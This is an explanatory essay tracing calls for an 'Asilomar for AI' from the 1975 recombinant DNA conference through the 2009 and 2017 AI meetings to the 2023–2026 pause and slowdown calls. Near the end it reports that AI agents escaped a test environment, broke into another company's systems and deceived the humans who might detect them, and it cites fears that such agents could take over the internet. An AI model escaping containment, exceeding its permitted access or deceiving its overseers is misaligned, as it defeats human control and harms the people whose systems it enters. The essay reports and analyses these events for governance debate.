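# Calls for an "Asilomar for AI", 2009 to 2026

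## What the 1975 Asilomar meeting did

An "Asilomar for AI" is a meeting at which AI researchers would agree on limits to their own work. The name refers to a February 1975 conference of about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The year before, leading biologists had asked their colleagues to pause certain gene-splicing experiments because nobody knew how dangerous they were. Over four days, the participants agreed on safety conditions for resuming the work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, then turned those conditions into detailed guidelines. AI researchers have met at the same centre twice, in 2009 and 2017, and since 2023 researchers and commentators have called for another such meeting.

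### A shelved experiment and a moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing one of the first such experiments, which would join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. Berg mainly wanted to know whether SV40 could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz was also curious whether *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, would copy the hybrid. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and nobody knew what its genes might do inside a gut bacterium.

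On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who had heard of the plan from Mertz, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Berg then consulted other scientists and decided that autumn to postpone the *E. coli* step. Donald Fredrickson was director of NIH when it issued its guidelines, so his history is partly a participant's account. Berg's group made the hybrid molecule in 1972 but did not put it into bacteria.

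One laboratory's restraint mattered less once joining DNA became easy. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, at two Californian universities, were using an enzyme that cuts DNA so that its ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. They joined two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another. Each plasmid held a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and the combined ring worked in *E. coli*. When Boyer described this at a research conference in June 1973, two listeners asked the chairs to make time to discuss the hazards. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

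Berg's committee published its answer as an open letter in July 1974. The signatories, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One was building plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA, which covered Berg's own shelved plan. They also urged care with other animal DNA, asked NIH to form an advisory committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

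This moratorium was narrower than its reputation suggests. It applied only to a stated list of experiments, a meeting was already planned, and there was no penalty for breaking it. It still seems to have held. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, found that scientists universally kept to it, even though some disagreed with it. The study lists the size of the field and the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seemed to matter.

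### Four days in February

Berg drew up the final invitation list himself. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives the attendance as 150, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The organisers had kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. David Baltimore, a virologist on the organising committee, opened by telling the audience that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

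Three working groups brought draft rules, and participants spent much of the meeting arguing over them. The group on plasmids proposed a long and strict classification of experiments. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without such restrictions, and the biochemist Maxine Singer asked what had changed in six months. By contrast, all but one member of the group on animal viruses thought existing laboratory rules for cancer viruses would be enough for most of the work. The dissenter, Andrew Lewis, wrote a one-page minority report asking that such experiments wait for safer carriers. A day later the group issued a unanimous report that moved much closer to his position.

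Much of that movement came from an idea that Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, pressed on the second day. Laboratories had so far relied on physical containment, barriers such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Brenner argued for adding biological containment, in which researchers would breed bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and had designed a safer carrier by morning.

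On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable if somebody fell ill. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports Berg's later recollection that they "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers then worked through the night on a statement. On the last morning, Brenner prompted a vote on ending the pause and proceeding with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. Participants were still disputing details of the containment levels when the lunch bell rang and Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. Most participants thus agreed to a framework that five organisers had drafted and would later finish.

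### Matching containment to risk

The final text rests on two principles: researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment, and they should match its effectiveness to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concedes that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so it recommends starting with strict containment and adjusting it as knowledge improves. It describes four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

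| Level | Physical measures | Bacteria and carriers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones arrive | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally swap genes |
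| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Clearly weakened outside the laboratory | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested and confined to the laboratory | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |

The pause continued for some experiments that were not in the table. Berg and colleagues wanted scientists to defer any cloning of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, any work with toxin genes, and any culture of more than ten litres that could make a harmful product.

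NIH's advisory committee, set up in October 1974, met the day after the conference closed and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. Writing permanent ones took another sixteen months. One subcommittee wrote a draft, which the full committee revised in July 1975. Critics sent letters, most of them complaining that the draft was too lax, and a second subcommittee rewrote it. In December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. After a public hearing in February 1976, Fredrickson released the guidelines on 23 June.

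*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) sets out the resulting scheme. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated maximum-security laboratory. Biological containment for *E. coli* had three levels. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain that survives poorly in the wild. EK2 meant a strain or carrier that geneticists had weakened further and tested in the laboratory. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Every permitted experiment needed both a P level and an EK level, so that one barrier would hold if the other failed.

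Berg's shelved experiment shows how the guidelines worked. A researcher who wanted to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli* in early 1977 would first have checked the list of prohibited experiments. The list included DNA from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk, but the institute rated SV40 as low risk, so the guidelines allowed the experiment. For DNA from an animal virus, they required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. NIH had not yet certified any EK3 system, so the researcher would have had to use P4 with EK2, and there were few P4 laboratories. Once the researcher had isolated a single clone and shown that it contained no harmful viral genes, the work could move to P3 with EK2.

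Berg postponed this experiment in 1971 on his own judgement, and the 1974 letter asked everyone to do the same. The Asilomar statement allowed it at the third of four physical containment levels with a weakened host. NIH required the fourth level for researchers using the hosts then available, so the government's rules were stricter than the scientists' own, at least for this class of experiment.

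### What gave the rules force

The Asilomar statement was not binding. Berg and colleagues could only "urge individual scientists" to use their proposals as a guide. The NIH guidelines had force because NIH paid for the research, and a laboratory that ignored them risked losing its funding. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards, describe the containment, and certify that suitable facilities and training were in place. Their institutions had to set up biohazard committees to inspect the equipment, and NIH's review panels checked the applicants' judgement of the risk.

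Fredrickson preferred this arrangement to a law. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he thought scientists would accept guidelines more readily and that NIH could revise them faster than Congress could amend a statute. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in having the agency that funded most of the research also police it.

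The other weakness was the guidelines' limited reach. Several federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon applied them to their own grantees, but a company spending its own money had no grant to lose. Accounts differ on whether companies complied voluntarily. The National Library of Medicine says the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories to comply. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress from the time, says most industries complied voluntarily, and Grace agrees. The voluntary account looks more likely, since a 1980 Senate bill, on which Congress took no action, would have required anyone outside the guidelines to at least notify the government of their work.

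Congress did not pass any of the other bills either. Members introduced at least twelve between 1976 and 1979, which ranged from licensing laboratories to a total moratorium. Some local governments did pass laws. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), halted certain work for three months and appointed a review board of residents. It then wrote the substance of the NIH guidelines into city law.

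### How the rules loosened

The strictest guidelines did not last long. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, which he never published, noting that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. NIH issued looser guidelines that December, which included a procedure for changing them, and added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them from outside biology. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies. In July 1981 it exempted work with that strain.

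The guidelines stayed compulsory, although Baltimore and a colleague proposed in April 1981 to turn them into a voluntary code with no punishments. According to Johnson's record, a working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. This contradicts *Distillations*, which says the guidelines became non-mandatory in 1981. They are still compulsory, and NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) lists them as a "term and condition of award". In August 2026 the agency proposed a broader biosafety policy to replace them, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October.

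The feared epidemics never happened, which is good evidence that the research was safer than many had thought in 1974, but much weaker evidence that the precautions worked. Grace could not establish whether the precautions would have prevented a disaster if the danger had been real, and notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed.

### The parts of the model

Henry Greely, who directed Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences, defined an "Asilomar" in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, written in early 2015. He described it as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. When the US government suspended funding in 2014 for some experiments that give viruses new abilities, he called that only "kind of" an Asilomar, because the government imposed it. In 2010 nearly 200 experts on deliberately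 altering the climate met at Asilomar itself and agreed on five recommendations, but Greely could find no express call for a moratorium.

His definition ends with the meeting. The 1975 meeting also led to rules that were later enforced, so the full model has four parts: a pause, a meeting, rules and enforcement. Scientists called the pause and kept to it without any penalty for breaking it. They also ran the meeting and drafted the first rules, which a government committee made up largely of scientists then expanded. A public agency that already funded most of the work, and could withdraw the money, enforced the rules. An AI proposal may use the Asilomar name but include only one or two of these parts, and principles agreed at a meeting do not by themselves bind a laboratory.

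## The AI meetings held at Asilomar in 2009 and 2017

In February 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, met in private at Asilomar to discuss the future of AI. The panel suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, brought about 160 people there for a conference, which agreed that advanced AI could mean "a profound change in the history of life on Earth".

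### The 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel in 2008 while he was AAAI's president, and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Unlike in 1974, when the scientists raising the alarm were doing the experiments themselves, the pressure came largely from outside the field. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting a "singularity", a moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz felt that sooner or later AI researchers "would have to make some sort of statement".

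The panel had 25 members, nearly all AI researchers. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody from machine ethics, their own field, had taken part. AAAI had asked the panel to consider, among other things, whether the field should write guidelines for research. The members split into three subgroups and talked by email and telephone for several months before they met at Asilomar. AAAI dates the meeting to 21 and 22 February 2009. The newspaper gave the date as 25 February, but AAAI's own record is more reliable. AAAI names 19 members in the group photograph.

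The chairs published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), which summarised each subgroup's findings.

The subgroup on long-term fears, led by the computer scientist David McAllester, considered the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway series of improvements. Panel members were generally sceptical of this, of a coming singularity and of any large-scale loss of control. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was. The subgroup also suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were improbable, explaining why scientists felt comfortable,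 and turning attention to nearer-term problems.

*The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports a conversation in which McAllester said that computers would definitely outthink humans eventually, possibly within a couple of decades. This view fits poorly with a campaign to tell the public that radical change was unlikely, though a person can hold it and still doubt that humans would lose control.

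The subgroup on shorter-term problems recommended work on privacy, smoother hand-overs between machines and people, and systems that can explain their reasoning. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about its victims over a long period before acting. The panel knew of no such case and wanted research on defences to start before one appeared.

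The third subgroup, on law and ethics, discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, for instance in choosing a medical treatment or a military target. Its members also asked what it would mean for machines to appear to care about people while feeling nothing, and recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the meeting had made him want to speak out about the amount of data being gathered on people's private lives.

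### How far the panel followed 1975

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar mainly because they thought it a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, but they also had in mind the biologists who met there in 1975. They shared the biologists' general aim of social responsibility among scientists and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there". In 1975 biologists urgently needed to deal with a sudden new ability, and a moratorium was in place. AI had been advancing gradually, at a pace many of its researchers found disappointing.

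Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about five years later, describe the meeting as "modeled after" the one in 1975. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the chairs copied the place, the theme and the intended style of report, but not the pause or the writing of safety rules. Selman's slides later contrast AI with recombinant DNA.

The New York Times story is harder to reconcile with the interim report. It opened with scientists debating whether to limit research that could lead to people losing control of computer systems. It added that some work might have to take place in a high-security laboratory, much like the physical containment of 1975. The interim report, published a month later, proposes neither limits nor special laboratories. The scientists may well have debated limits, since AAAI had put research guidelines on the agenda and the chairs were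 summarising only some of the findings. But a reader of the newspaper would have expected the panel to end up much closer to the biologists' position than it did.

In the same story, Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, advised scientists to engage the public early and cited genetically modified food as a warning. "If you wait too long and the sides become entrenched," he said, people end up talking past each other. The AI panel had waited almost five months to discuss its meeting in public. On 15 July, six members joined the chairs for a one-hour session at a conference in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announced the session as a presentation of highlights. The audience was probably mostly other AI researchers. The panel's planned outreach to everyone else consisted largely of explaining why the scientists were not worried, which was narrower than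 the engagement Berg recommended.

### What came after the panel

The panel seems never to have produced a final report. Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), a reprint of the interim text in a book on the singularity, still described the final version as forthcoming, and AAAI's page on the panel offers only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena. The reprint included a reply by Itamar Arel, who thought the panel's caution reflected frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that a breakthrough might still come fairly soon, and that simply dismissing the more dramatic scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

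Selman recalled that in 2009 panel members had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed this mainly to machines beginning to see and hear. Older methods for planning and reasoning had assumed that a system would receive usable information about its surroundings, and now it could. He also pointed to neural networks, which had improved unexpectedly once researchers had far more data and computing power, and to unprecedented commercial investment.

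Selman did not conclude that AI researchers should do what the biologists had done. Recombinant DNA experiments had posed an immediate risk to laboratory workers and the public, and containment was a practical way to reduce it. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder. These included face recognition, which already existed, and the autonomy that self-driving cars need. This objection concerns the technology itself, so it would apply even if every AI researcher had wanted a moratorium. Selman preferred to build safeguards into the systems, for example by proving mathematically that their behaviour would stay within set bounds.

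The 2009 panel's most lasting product was another study, designed to run for a hundred years. Horvitz felt that one meeting could not deal with so many questions, and he proposed the study to Stanford University in early 2014. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) describes how a standing committee recruits a new panel every five years to assess how AI is developing and how it affects society. The project began that December. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018) say that the 2009 panel was intentionally "largely field-internal" and that Horvitz wanted the new study to look outward as well. The new study's first panel of 17 included scholars of law, political science and economics, along with five people who had served in 2009.

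That panel's report suggests that not everyone shared the change of mood Selman described. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It recommended more AI expertise in government and more resources for research on AI's fairness, security, privacy and effects on society. The study can advise governments and researchers but has no authority over them.

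### FLI's 2017 conference

The 2017 Asilomar meeting was the sequel to an AI conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in 2015. FLI invited every participant. The meeting began with a two-day workshop for researchers who held FLI grants, followed by two and a half days of talks and panels on economics, human-level AI, superintelligence, law and ethics (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). Horvitz and Selman sat on the organising committee, and eight members of the 2009 panel, including Selman, were on the attendance list.

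The guest list was much broader than in 2009. It included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Elon Musk, who was also one of the sponsors. Economists, philosophers and law scholars attended, as did representatives of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. Wendell Wallach, who had pointed out the absence of machine ethicists in 2009, spoke on the ethics panel. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger's account of attending, describes a group of mostly Americans and Europeans who realised that they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

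Published attendance figures differ widely. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan 2024), a critical study of the conference, gives a figure of over 1,000. FLI's lists of people in the group photograph and people missing from it total 157, including the organisers and one person FLI could not identify. The lists omit at least one speaker, Hassabis, so the true figure is probably around 160, close to the 150 who attended in 1975. The larger figure may mistakenly count people who signed the principles afterwards.

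### Drafting the 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers began drafting before the meeting. They read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and condensed the overlapping ones into draft principles. They then surveyed the invitees and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups reviewed the new draft, adding some principles, rewording others, and in several cases producing rival versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers asked all the attendees about each version and kept only those that at least 90% supported, which left 23 principles.

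Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex sat with a philosophy professor who explained the moral reasoning behind each proposal and calmly led the group to an answer. At other tables, people rolled their eyes or nearly came to blows. Alexander thought most of the proposals were "generic platitudes".

The voting rule probably encouraged that. If all 160 or so people answered the survey, 17 objectors could remove a proposal, so anything precise or demanding was likely to fail. The biologists' show of hands in 1975 was looser, but it let a majority adopt specific restrictions that some prominent scientists opposed.

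One of the 23 principles is to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it because he disliked unjustified assumptions of any kind. But he told FLI that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI.

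### What the principles asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups its 23 principles under three headings, with five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. One of the research principles reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The ethics and values principles cover privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons, among other topics. One longer-term principle is that AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

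That last principle comes closest to the subject of the 1975 rules but is much less detailed. A biologist in 1976 could look up a planned experiment in the NIH guidelines and find which cabinets, air pressure and strain of bacteria it required. An AI researcher planning a self-improving system in 2017 would have found no list of measures, no threshold at which they applied and nobody appointed to check them. The principle on corner-cutting also leaves its safety standards unspecified. A few of the others are more concrete. Under one, an autonomous system that takes part in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit.

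Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of FLI's founders, defended the vagueness. He told Gizmodo in 2017 that he hoped people would interpret the call for "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools as well as how powerful those tools were. The same article noted that the principles had no provision for enforcement or updating and did not call for oversight by any government or institution. The principles were not binding, even on the people who signed them, and Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented them as material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

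Voluntary norms can still matter. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, gave Gizmodo the example of the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not joined but, he said, obeyed anyway for fear of condemnation. The comparison is optimistic, because other governments can tell whether a country has laid mines and condemn it, but it is much harder to accuse a laboratory of breaking a principle that can be read in many ways.

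More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose founders took part. FLI now counts 5,720 signatures. TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles* reports that California endorsed the principles in 2018. FLI cited them in its 2023 letter calling for a pause.

The conference may have mattered more for making AI safety research respectable. Slate Star Codex describes a well-received talk on "breaking the taboo" around the subject. The speaker told of a young researcher who hid his interest in it from his professor, then discovered that the professor was secretly working on it too. The blogger thought the meeting convinced everyone present that everyone else valued such research, whether or not they did. This is one guest's impression, but the programme partly supports it. FLI gave a whole afternoon to superintelligence,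 the kind of subject the 2009 panel had wanted to turn the public's attention away from.

### The two meetings against the 1975 model

| | 1975 | 2009 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Voluntary, for listed experiments | None | None |
| Meeting | About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists | Panel of 25, nearly all AI researchers | About 160 people from AI, business, law, economics and philosophy |
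| Rules | Containment levels matched to risk | None, only suggestions for research and outreach | 23 general principles |
| Enforcement | Conditions on NIH funding | None | None |

The AI meetings produced no detailed rules partly because AI researchers had not paused their work. In 1975, biologists who wanted to resume their experiments had a strong reason to accept restrictions, because the moratorium was due to last until they agreed on terms. The AI researchers could continue their work even if they failed to agree or agreed only on generalities.

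Enforcement would have been difficult even with better rules. NIH could insist on its guidelines because it paid for most of the research. In 2017, as Aguirre told Gizmodo, much of the real progress in AI was coming from large companies such as Google, IBM and Facebook, which did not depend on a public agency for funding. FLI could have attached conditions to its research grants. But the grant-holders at its workshop were mostly studying AI safety or governance, so the conditions would not have applied to the laboratories building the most powerful systems.

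## Calls for a pause and a new meeting, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause, which neither of the AI meetings had done. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Commentators compared the proposed pause with the biologists' moratorium of 1974, and some wanted AI researchers to hold their own Asilomar. The idea returned in autumn 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down.

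### The March 2023 letter

The signatories quoted the 2017 Asilomar principle that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and complained that nobody was doing so. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including Bart Selman's. He had argued after the 2009 meeting that AI would be much harder to restrict than recombinant DNA.

FLI proposed that laboratories and independent experts spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system meeting them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

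FLI did not propose a meeting to write the joint protocols, and it named no host or date. The biologists' 1974 letter had proposed an international meeting for early the next year, so those who stopped work knew roughly when to expect a decision. FLI did not mention the biologists' moratorium. Its examples of technologies that society had paused were human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and research that gives viruses new abilities.

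No leading laboratory paused training, no government imposed a moratorium, and companies went on to build systems far more powerful than GPT-4. One likely reason is that most of the people on FLI's list of prominent signatories were asking others to stop. The list includes three research scientists at DeepMind but nobody from OpenAI. In 1974, by contrast, Berg, Boyer and Cohen were asking colleagues to join them in giving up experiments they could have done themselves.

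Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later gave a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. This is a reasonable objection to six months of laboratory research, but it is less convincing against the rest of FLI's plan, since governments could have set up regulators and settled who was liable without waiting for more dangerous models.

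### Who drew the parallel with 1975

Rogers (2023), who had covered the 1975 meeting as a journalist, compared the two letters in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*. He noticed that both started with a fairly specific worry and came to stand for many others. The biologists were concerned about accidentally creating new diseases, but their opponents were soon discussing viruses that could kill a single racial group and engineered salmon that could wreck coastal ecosystems. After FLI's letter, people moved on just as quickly to surveillance states, nuclear war and mass unemployment.

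Rogers did not propose another meeting. He recalled the biologists' unspoken fear that if they did not write their own rules, Congress would write much stricter ones, and he expected politicians to write the rules for AI anyway. The European Union adopted its AI Act the following year, so he was at least partly right. He also saw little urgency, because he thought an AI would have to become conscious before it could threaten humanity.

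An incident in 2026 weakened that last argument. A group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, an account of a panel discussion that September, describes hundreds of agents coordinating over an extended period and taking steps to deceive the humans who might detect them. The agents did limited damage, but more capable ones could do much more, whether or not they are conscious.

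Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, also from 2023, came closer to asking for a new Asilomar. It argued that the 2017 conference had produced only principles, and that AI needed an industry-wide agreement on which kinds of research were hazardous and how to limit them. The biologists' working groups had done this for recombinant DNA. They knew what experiments their colleagues were planning, whereas OpenAI, as Quartz pointed out, would not disclose how it had trained GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

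Quartz also reported Berg's observation that scientists at the 1975 meeting acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. AI companies would presumably find it just as hard to classify their own models as hazardous, and they have much more money at stake.

In May 2023, AI leaders signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Stop Me Before I Kill Again* (2023) compared the signatories unfavourably with the biologists, who had held a conference, assessed the dangers and recommended precautions. This is a fair criticism of the May statement, which proposed no measures, but FLI's letter had proposed many.

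The most detailed proposal for a meeting came from Fadi Chehadé, who runs the investment firm Ethos. In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, Chehadé (2024) argued that scientists should design the limits on AI because they understand better than most people how their creations might develop. He thought governments were too slow and companies were too busy competing. He cited Asilomar as a precedent, but his main model was the 1957 conference at Pugwash in Canada, where 22 scientists met to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. He proposed a meeting of no more than two dozen AI scientists from all the leading countries, free of commercial and political pressure. Companies would adopt their framework voluntarily, and governments would turn it into law only if necessary.

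Chehadé's two requirements are hard to meet together. The people who best understand the newest AI systems mostly work for the companies that build them. His example of a suitable participant, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had resigned from Google to speak freely, but scientists who leave a company gradually know less about what it is doing. Neither precedent supports leaving governments until last. Governments negotiated the nuclear treaties that Chehadé credits to Pugwash, and NIH began enforcing rules on recombinant DNA without waiting to see whether voluntary ones would fail.

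Other writers used the 1975 Asilomar conference mainly as evidence that regulation need not stifle research. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws this lesson. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a similar case for regulating AI before companies release it, and points to decades of recombinant DNA research without a documented public health incident. That record is good evidence that strict rules can coexist with productive science, but not that the rules averted a disaster.

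In *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, a single undated slide that links to papers from 2026, the Cambridge computer scientist Crowcroft likened AI to recombinant DNA and called it "too dangerous to let loose". He suggested research on human-centred AI as a remedy and, presumably as a joke, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He used the Asilomar name as a slogan, since the slide mentions a conference only in its title.

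A meeting about AI did take place at Asilomar in April 2026, when more than 100 experts discussed the narrower subject of nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles, including that AI must never initiate the use of nuclear weapons and that developers should assess new capabilities before releasing them. The conference's secretariat adopted the text, drawing on the experts' discussions. The paper describes itself as the first statement of an "ongoing Asilomar Process", but it sets no thresholds and no schedule of precautions, so it resembles the 2017 principles much more than the 1975 rules.

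### The slowdown calls of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted Washington's help in building a plan to slow AI down. They hoped the US government would back an international framework that could do this, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The blogger Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

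These employees resemble the biologists of 1974 more closely than FLI's signatories do, because they were raising concerns about their own work. The biologists stopped the work themselves, since a scientist like Berg could cancel an experiment in his own laboratory. An engineer at OpenAI cannot pause the company, so the employees asked a government for the means to slow down.

Other scientists have appealed to governments. In September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and urged states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In October 2026, some 400 scientists called for a global oversight body. Under these proposals, scientists would warn and advise while states made the binding rules, whereas at an Asilomar the scientists would write the first rules.

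Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
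2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed with him the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a span of nine hours.

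None of this amounted to a moratorium. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed that companies could build it safely. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. Their access makes it easier to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but does not by itself slow AI development.

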